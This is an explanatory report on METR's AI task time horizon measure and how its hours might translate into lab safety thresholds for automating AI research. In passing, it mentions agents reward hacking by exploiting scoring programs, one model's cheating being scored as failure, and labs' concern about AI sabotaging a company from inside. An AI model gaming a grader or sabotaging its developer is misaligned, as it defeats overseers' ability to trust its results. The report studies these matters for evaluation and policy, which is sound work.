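# Translating AI task time horizons into thresholds for automating AI research

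## What does a task time horizon measure?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work on a task over many steps. Its task time horizon measures its ability as the length of task it should complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

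METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full method and puts the 50% horizon of GPT-2, a 2019 model, at two seconds. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, at just under twelve hours in a post on its modelling assumptions.

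The measure matters for AI policy because METR built it to track progress towards automated AI research. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, said on the AXRP podcast (episode 47, 2026) that METR worries most about AI systems supplying much of the labour behind AI progress and so speeding it up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has defined one capability level as the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. A time horizon can indicate how far off that level is only if its hours can be translated into the work of a whole job, which depends on how the hours are derived.

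### The tasks and the human clock

An ordinary benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Models start near zero and saturate it within a few years, meaning they solve nearly every task and their scores no longer show which of the strong models is better. METR wanted a single scale that could measure both GPT-2 and much later models, so it collected tasks of very different lengths and ranked them by how long they take humans.

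The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which METR (2026) released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of a software developer's work that take one to thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 157 are from HCAST, a METR collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from one minute to about thirty hours. The remaining five are eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench.

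In one nine-minute task, for example, the agent must fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it must write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it must make a tool for testing trading strategies thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips. In one of the RE-Bench problems, it must repair a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) have been scrambled. All these tasks are self-contained, the instructions state the goal, and a program can score the result.

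Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations in November 2026. That update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

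Every task needs a human completion time. METR pays professionals in the relevant field, with about five years of experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, plus a bonus if they succeed, and have no prior familiarity with the project. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow worker distorts less than the ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. If nobody attempted or finished the task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

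The calculation leaves out failed human attempts. On the longer tasks in the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Rein defends leaving the failures out because they can have many causes. The person may never have used a particular tool, got bored, or quit early to move on to a task with a likelier bonus. That is reasonable, but a task that half the experts fail is presumably harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, took the failures into account and got horizons 28% to 47% higher.

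Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a deeper objection with Rein. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so might solving an easy differential equation, for people who know how. Measured by time, the two tasks are equally hard, but far fewer people can do the second.

Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few humans can, but fail at everyday errands, so the rarity of the knowledge a task requires is a poor guide to whether they can do it. He hopes that task length better reflects the number of actions required, or "agency", though he admitted that this is hard to define precisely. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly argues that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

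The data partly support using human time as a proxy for difficulty. Kwa and colleagues regressed the models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time and found an R² of about 0.8, which is high for such a crude proxy. Some tasks may still be quick for people but hard for models, or the reverse.

### From runs to a curve

To test a model, METR gives it a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and returns the result of each action to the model. Staff tune this setup on a small, separate set of tasks to avoid trivial failures. The resulting agent then attempts every task in the main suite several times, within limits on time and text. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, reports six runs per task; the original paper used eight. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent passes by exploiting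 the scoring program instead of doing the task.

METR counts each run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks already have a right or wrong answer, such as a file name. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, METR sets the passing score at human level. For HCAST tasks, this is the target score the human workers were trying to reach, and for RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

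The result is a success rate for every task, and METR fits a curve through these rates:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds at it. For each agent separately, the fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so sixteen near-copies count as four tasks.

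The parameter h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the exponential becomes 1, and p is one half for any β. The slope, β, sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, p depends on the ratio of t to h, so going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). For an agent with h = 2 hours, it gives the following predictions for two possible slopes.

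| Human completion time | Predicted success, β = 1 | Predicted success, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is one half, which is two hours in both columns. The two agents share that horizon, but the second is much more reliable on one-hour tasks and much less likely to complete an eight-hour one. The 80% horizon is the length at which each agent's curve reaches 80%, which is 30 minutes for the first agent and an hour for the second.

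The formula assumes that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty for the AIs barely rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, and rose at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. So an agent gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to convert long horizons into job automation, because the assumption fails mainly for short tasks. But there are few long tasks, their human times are mostly estimates, and METR's error bars for long horizons are wide.

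### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take a human. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) on the limits of the measure, described the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The most common mistake is to read the horizon as the time an agent can work on its own, an interpretation METR firmly rejects. On tasks that agents complete, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent may have an eight-hour horizon even if it finishes in twenty minutes, or run unattended all night with a horizon of only an hour.

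The word "serial" is important in that description because a large volume of output, which AI systems produce easily, does not by itself lengthen the time horizon. If an AI solved a thousand mathematics problems in a row, each of which would take a person an hour, METR would call this a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split the problems among them and finish in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

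The 50% success rate used to define a time horizon is an average over tasks that differ a great deal, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR, which at the time put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, looked at how the model did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

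If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, a user who ran it five times would get at least one success about 97% of the time. With GPT-5's actual pattern, retrying helps only on the middle third of tasks, and not on those the agent always fails. A horizon of X hours also doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than X. Some work is worth automating only if it goes right at least 98% of the time, as METR's author pointed out, and an agent's failures may take more human effort to repair as its tasks get longer.

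A time horizon also depends on the kind of work, so a two-hour horizon on coding tasks is weak evidence that an AI can do two-hour tasks in general. METR's suite is mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and a follow-up study by METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### Single tasks and whole jobs

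METR also rejects the inference that an AI with an eight-hour horizon, the length of a working day, could do anyone's job. Of the misreadings, this one bears most on the automation of research. METR times people who are new to each project, so a task that takes them eight hours may take an established employee much less time. Horizons also differ between fields. And most jobs are messier than METR's tasks because they involve dealing with people and reaching goals that no program can score.

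When the longest AI time horizon was roughly an hour, Epoch AI, a research institute, asked why people were still writing their own emails, since most emails take less than an hour to write. People may be underusing the tools they have, which would explain some of this, but Epoch AI focused mainly on limits in the AI systems themselves.

One such difficulty is that a job contains a mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in research work, the company's agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models. If one person does all three, no single success rate describes how much of their job an agent could take over, because the average could be high even if the weakest part still needed a person.

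A horizon describes single tasks, while a threshold such as Anthropic's describes a job, and this mismatch remains however long the horizon gets. METR's author asked what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the person's job with no one else involved. He saw no right answer, because the task suite he was describing has no tasks in which an agent and a human go back and forth.

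## What would it mean to automate an entry-level AI researcher?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. All three frameworks include thresholds for automating AI research, because AI systems that do this research could improve AI faster than people can check the results for danger. METR and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use their own thresholds. Some of these thresholds concern whether AI can replace people in a job, and others concern how much it speeds up research.

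### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive on its own, but none for AI research. The company added one in October 2024. According to ETO AGORA's archive entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would cross it if it could either take over the whole job of a junior researcher who works for the company remotely, or bring about a "dramatic acceleration" in how fast AI development scales up.

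In March 2025, Anthropic split the alternatives into separate levels in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). A model reaches the lower level, AI R&D-4 (the entry-level researcher threshold), if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic promised to protect any model that reached this level against theft by non-state attackers. It also promised an "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. At this level, Anthropic was mainly concerned about an AI sabotaging the company from inside.

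The higher level, AI R&D-5, kept the phrase about dramatic acceleration and quantified it. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms added a further 2.8-fold a year, and improvements made after the main training run added a further threefold. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year in "effective compute". Anthropic would consider the level reached if it saw or projected two years of such growth in one year, which is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

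Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes automating an entry-level researcher as "a very high threshold of robust, long-horizon competence", which a model would not meet just by doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks. Anthropic expects a junior researcher to stay on course for several weeks, investigate problems, work with other people and show broad judgement about the situation. It believed Claude Opus 4.5 would struggle with these even with a remote employee's information and access, but thought it plausible that models with very good scaffolding were not far from the threshold.

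Anthropic judges its own models. One internal team tested Opus 4.5 and wrote a report, another team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision.

The 2025 policy gives task lengths only for an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic considered falling short of this checkpoint enough to rule out a model reaching the full thresholds. A model that reached the checkpoint would be tested for those thresholds. So Anthropic thought the job was safely out of reach for models below the checkpoint, but the policy doesn't specify how much further a model would have to go to do it. The policy also gives no success rate for the tasks, so the checkpoint isn't a time horizon in the strict sense.

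### The threshold after February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy, from 24 February 2026, dropped the entry-level researcher threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, that a single threshold replaced the two levels. It applies to a model that could "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year", which is how Anthropic had previously spelled out AI R&D-5.

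Anthropic also dropped its commitment to write an affirmative case. It now recommends that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" about catastrophic risk at this capability level, but does not promise to do so unilaterally. A model that could do everything a junior researcher does, but did not double the pace of AI progress, would not cross the new research threshold. A separate new category for high-stakes sabotage covers part of the old concern.

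In version 3.0, doubling the rate of progress could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it means doubling the rate at which aggregate AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity. Its summaries of the next two updates, up to version 3.3 in May 2026, mention no further change to this definition.

Anthropic still used the entry-level job as part of an argument in its February 2026 risk report, where it claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic inferred from this that the risk of its models automating any kind of research was very low.

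By July, the comparison was with more senior researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the danger as AI that could take over all the work of "large, top-tier teams" of researchers, or speed it up dramatically. Anthropic found that the model fell short because the company had not observed a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI, and because the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones".

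### Other organisations' thresholds

METR's threshold is much higher than a doubling, though it measures something different. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR defined the danger as AI "speeding up AI researchers by >10X", compared with researchers who have no AI assistance. METR would also count AI that caused a rapid intelligence explosion in some other way, where an intelligence explosion means AI systems quickly building better AI systems.

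METR argued that a tenfold speed-up would probably require AI to do nearly all engineering with minimal oversight. Reviewing, correcting and understanding an AI's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, at least in some areas. If researchers must still spend a tenth of the original time on every piece of work, they can work at most ten times faster, even if the AI takes no time.

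OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it either by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

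Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, also has separate levels for acceleration and automation. At the acceleration level, AI makes AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically. At the automation level, AI can do all the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost. Both companies revise their frameworks, so later versions may differ.

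The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point when a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than "stop using AIs for software engineering". The choice is hypothetical, so nobody has to lose a job. The AI has to be worth more to the company than all its human engineers together, but those engineers may still be doing useful work. The milestone does not cover the people who decide which experiments are worth running.

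| Threshold | Whole job or part | Seniority | Coding or research | Replacement or acceleration | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, entry-level researcher (March 2025 to February 2026) | Whole job | Entry level | Both | Replacement | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, two years of progress in one (2026) | Neither; measures overall progress | None given | Both | Acceleration | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Part, as an assistant | Mid-career | Both | Acceleration | OpenAI |
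| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Whole job | Above human scientists | Both | Either | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | Neither; measures overall progress | None given | Both | Acceleration | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind, automation (2025) | Whole teams | All levels | Both | Replacement | Google DeepMind |
| METR, more than tenfold | Part or whole | None given | Both | Acceleration | METR |
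| Automated Coder | Whole job | All levels | Coding only | Replacement | No formal judge |

None of these definitions includes a time horizon. The AI Futures Project's forecasters assume that the Automated Coder requires a certain 80% horizon, but only as an input to their forecast. METR considered a 50% horizon of 20 hours too short for its tenfold threshold but did not say what would be long enough. To derive a horizon from a threshold, one has to start with the work the job involves.

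### Why a job has no single length

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: generating and prioritising ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Task length varies a great deal within each stage. Running an experiment may mean entering one command, or spreading a large training run over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks focus mainly on software engineering and neglect work such as choosing between research ideas.

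The tasks in a job also depend on each other. A researcher who discovers in March that a dataset has wrong labels needs to remember this in June, when a colleague's results look too good. After each experiment, she has to decide whether to repeat it, change it or give up on the idea, usually without written instructions. She also has to find out what her colleagues have already tried. An agent might complete every task someone gives it and still be unable to do her job, because the person assigning the tasks would have to remember earlier findings and choose what to do next.

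The length of a task depends partly on who divides up the work. A three-week investigation is a single 120-hour task for a researcher who works alone. If a supervisor plans every step and checks every result, the same investigation becomes 60 two-hour tasks. An agent needs a much shorter time horizon to do the two-hour tasks, but the supervisor is then doing part of the junior researcher's job.

An invented example, not based on any survey of researchers, shows how much of a junior researcher's work an agent with a given time horizon could do. Suppose that the researcher works 2,000 hours a year, spending 600 hours on 300 two-hour tasks, 800 hours on 50 two-day tasks of 16 hours each, and 600 hours on five three-week projects of 120 hours each. Suppose too that the agent's chance of success follows METR's curve with a slope of β = 1, so that p = 1 / (1 + t/h).

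| 50% horizon | Hours in tasks no longer than the horizon | Hours in tasks the agent should complete | Number of tasks the agent should complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30% | 20% | 44% |
| 16 hours | 70% | 50% | 82% |
| 120 hours (three weeks) | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| 2,000 hours (one year) | 100% | 98% | over 99% |

With a 16-hour horizon, the agent completes 82% of the year's tasks, but these account for only half the working hours, because most tasks are short while most of the time goes into longer ones. When the horizon reaches three weeks, the length of the longest project, the agent still fails at half of the projects. Few employers would say that someone who finished two or three projects out of five was doing the whole job.

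The result is sensitive to the mix of task lengths. If 300 of the hours spent on short tasks went into three-week projects instead, the share of hours covered by a 16-hour horizon would fall from 50% to 39%. Two companies could therefore need AI with quite different horizons to replace their entry-level researchers.

The example also favors the agent, because it treats each task as separate and clearly specified and assumes that someone notices every failure without effort. A year-long horizon measured on such tasks would nominally cover 98% of the hours, but it would not show whether the agent could choose the tasks itself.

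### Replacing a researcher and speeding up research

An AI could replace a junior researcher without making research much faster. Suppose junior staff's work takes up 40% of a project's time, and AI reduces this to zero. The project still takes 60% of the original time, so it goes about 1.7 times as fast. Senior researchers still have to decide what to do with the results, and experiments still have to wait for computer chips. Chan and colleagues list limited computing power among the factors that could reduce any speedup.

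However, a company that can automate one junior researcher can run many copies in parallel, day and night and faster than people work, for as long as it has the computing power, as Chan and colleagues point out. Thousands of extra junior researchers could try ideas that nobody currently has time for. How much this would help depends on whether research is short of labour or short of chips and good judgement, and the definition of an entry-level job doesn't settle that.

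Even doubling researchers' output would probably not double AI progress. Anthropic estimates that the yearly gain from 2018 to 2024 was 35-fold, made up of 4.2-fold from growth in computing power multiplied by 8.4-fold from better algorithms and later improvements. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, those other improvements would have to reach about 290-fold in a year to fit two years of progress into one, a gain that would take about 2.7 years at the old pace. This rough calculation accepts Anthropic's estimates as given, and the company calls one of them informal, but it shows why the clarification in version 3.1 set a higher threshold than the looser reading.

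Research could also speed up without AI replacing any junior researchers. Suppose that AI does 60% of every researcher's work, at all levels of seniority, and that reviewing its output takes 10% of the original time. Each researcher then needs half the time for the same work and gets twice as much done. AI replaces none of them, because each still has some work that it can't do.

This possibility weakens the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. If an AI can't do an entry-level job, that is good evidence that it can't replace a whole research team, but much weaker evidence that it can't speed the team up. The July determination is better on this point because Anthropic considered acceleration and substitution separately.

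The more AI speeds up researchers, the closer it comes to automating an entry-level one. If it makes them twice as fast, they can still spend half the original time on their own work and on reviewing the AI's. At ten times faster, they have only a tenth of the original time for both, so the AI would already be doing nearly everything that a junior researcher does.

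## How fast is the time horizon growing, and how uncertain is it?

How soon agents reach the time horizon a research job requires depends on how fast horizons grow. METR's published estimates of the doubling time range from 89 to 207 days, and most of the difference comes from which years they include.

### The doubling times

To estimate a doubling time, METR plots each leading model's 50% horizon against the model's announcement date. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling makes a straight line, and the slope of the best-fitting line gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to models from 2019 to early 2025 and got 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. METR found that linear growth and hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, both fitted the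 data from these years much worse.

METR repeated the exercise in January 2026 with the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite, using three windows. The table below calculates growth per year as 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

| Task suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | A five-hour horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 17 hours |
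| Time Horizon 1.1, plus older values for models before 2023 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 18 hours |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 35 hours |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 87 hours |

The 196-day figure mixes two suites because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new one.

The estimated growth rate depends on the window because growth was slow until about the middle of 2024. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, had one of about five minutes on the new suite. That is roughly seven doublings in a little over five years, or one every nine months. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached 320 minutes, which is six more doublings in 18 months. A line fitted from 2019 therefore shows slower growth than one fitted from 2024, which covers mainly the fast period. The window since 2023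 also includes a flat stretch, as GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in the March 2023 version and 3.6 in the November version.

Kwa and colleagues suspected in 2025 that growth was speeding up. OpenAI's o3 model was far enough above the long-run trend that chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.006). But they had little confidence in a trend for 2024 and 2025 alone, since it rested on seven models. METR's January figures rest on more models, but still not many. The interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days, which means growth of between about fivefold and elevenfold a year. METR gave no interval for the 89-day estimate.

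Changing the tasks also changed the doubling times, which on the old suite were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new suite lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but this accounts for little of the shift.

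Fithian's finding that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for AIs than two-minute ones is another reason for caution about the 89-day figure. Leading models crossed that range mostly in 2024. The time horizon rose from five minutes with GPT-4o in May to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December, doubling every two to three months. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (60 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later (320 minutes), each doubling took a little under four months. These are rough calculations from pairs of models with wide error bars, but they suggest that part of the fast growth since 2024 came from crossing a range where longer tasks are barely harder, which leading models have now passed.

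Several later sources also give a doubling time of about four months, which is eightfold growth a year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four months, and the AI Futures Project used 4 to 4.5 months in its forecast. Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, but the original paper gave seven months for the whole period. Four months is closer to the newer suite's result since 2023. All these figures rely on METR's measurements, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

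A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how the choice of window affects predictions. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster than that trend. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by March her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

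### Why the growth rate is surer than the horizons

The table below gives some of METR's 50% horizons on the new suite. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations on 3 March 2026, so values from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

| Model | Published value | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | Before correction | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
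| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before correction | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | Before correction | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | Before correction | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before correction | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | After correction | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating scored as failure | After correction | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |

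METR gets these intervals by redrawing its task families, tasks and runs at random many times and recalculating the horizon each time. The intervals show how much the estimated horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. For most models, the true horizon could plausibly be half or twice the published one.

The doubling time is less uncertain than these intervals suggest, because errors in the horizons tend to affect all models together. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AIs, every model would get a longer horizon, and the trend line would move up without becoming steeper. ErnestScribbler tested this for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

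This protection fails if the error differs between short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found this problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with estimated repair times. The horizon there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The estimated times for the easiest bugs were too short compared with how long METR's contractors took to fix them. Weaker models mainly solve easy tasks, so their measured horizons were too short and growth looked faster than it was.

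ErnestScribbler points to a similar possible bias, which METR's public data cannot confirm or rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and METR would underestimate both the horizons of the best models and the rate of growth.

### The correction of March 2026

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep success curves, based on the square of the slope. This kind of penalty, called regularization, is meant to stop estimates from becoming extreme, but it made every agent's curve a little flatter than the data justified.

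A flatter curve can lengthen the 50% horizon considerably. Suppose an agent completes 80% of two-hour tasks. If the slope β is 1, its predicted success rate falls to 50% at eight hours. If β is 0.8, it falls to 50% at 11.3 hours.

This affects the strongest models most, because the suite has few tasks longer than their horizons to constrain the far end of the curve. METR reported in its post on modelling assumptions that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. Removing the penalty generally raised the 80% horizons.

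The correction makes little difference to the growth rate. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. If the full cut applied to Claude Opus 4.5 and none of it to GPT-4o, the six doublings between them would become about 5.7, and the average doubling time would rise by 6%.

### How much the analysis can move one horizon

In the same post, METR's researcher looked for other choices that could affect the results and focused on Claude Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the edge of the suite. Most of the alternatives he tried reduced the model's 50% horizon.

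| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Use one slope for all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Allow for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks only and allow for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The change to short tasks improves the model's record but shortens its 50% horizon. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. If the formula predicts 99.9% success and the agent manages 90%, those failures count so heavily that they flatten the whole fitted curve, which moves the 50% point out to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% sooner, while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours. An agent's results on ten-minute tasks can therefore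 shift the estimate of how well it does on tasks that take a day or more.

METR tried about ten other ways to fit the curve, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. To compare the methods, METR hid one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the agents' results on it. The method that used a single slope for all models did best, which suggests that METR's usual practice of fitting a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. The shared-slope method gives a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, about 30% below the published figure.

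The 40% drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few problems. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, including all five RE-Bench research problems, with a request that developers not train on them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of those five problems and solved three others between a quarter and half of the time. Opus 4.6 solved three of these four problems every time and the fourth 86% of the time.

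Such a jump could mean that the model had seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve making something run better or faster. METR therefore thinks the scores are probably genuine, and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. For other models, leaving out the public tasks usually changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%.

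The human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded, because someone was unusually slow or guessed too high. This inflates the horizons of the models that can solve them.

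METR can't remove the noise from its data, so it estimated the noise's effect by adding more. It created 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels, recalculated the horizon for each copy, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. With METR's usual curve, this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25% to 40%. With a single slope shared by all models, which already gives a shorter horizon, the reduction was 3% to 6%. These estimates are very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

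Other adjustments, such as ErnestScribbler's allowance for failed human attempts, lengthened the horizons. METR's researcher didn't include that change and considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of method.

If growth continues, even a large error in the horizon makes only a modest difference to when a threshold is reached. Going from 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest value in the table, to 11 hours 59 minutes takes slightly more than one doubling, or about five months at the 131-day doubling time. The full interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months.

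### The limit of the task suite

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR needs some tasks the agent can do and others it can't. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that agents couldn't do. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated.

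None of METR's tasks takes more than about 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 is more than twice as long as any task METR tested. David Rein of METR warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) argued in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be a statistical artefact, because nobody could say how much better Opus 4.6 was than earlier models.

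In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". On the same day, METR added a notice to its page of estimates that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. The figure is therefore a lower bound, consistent with the doubling times of three to four months but also with much faster growth.

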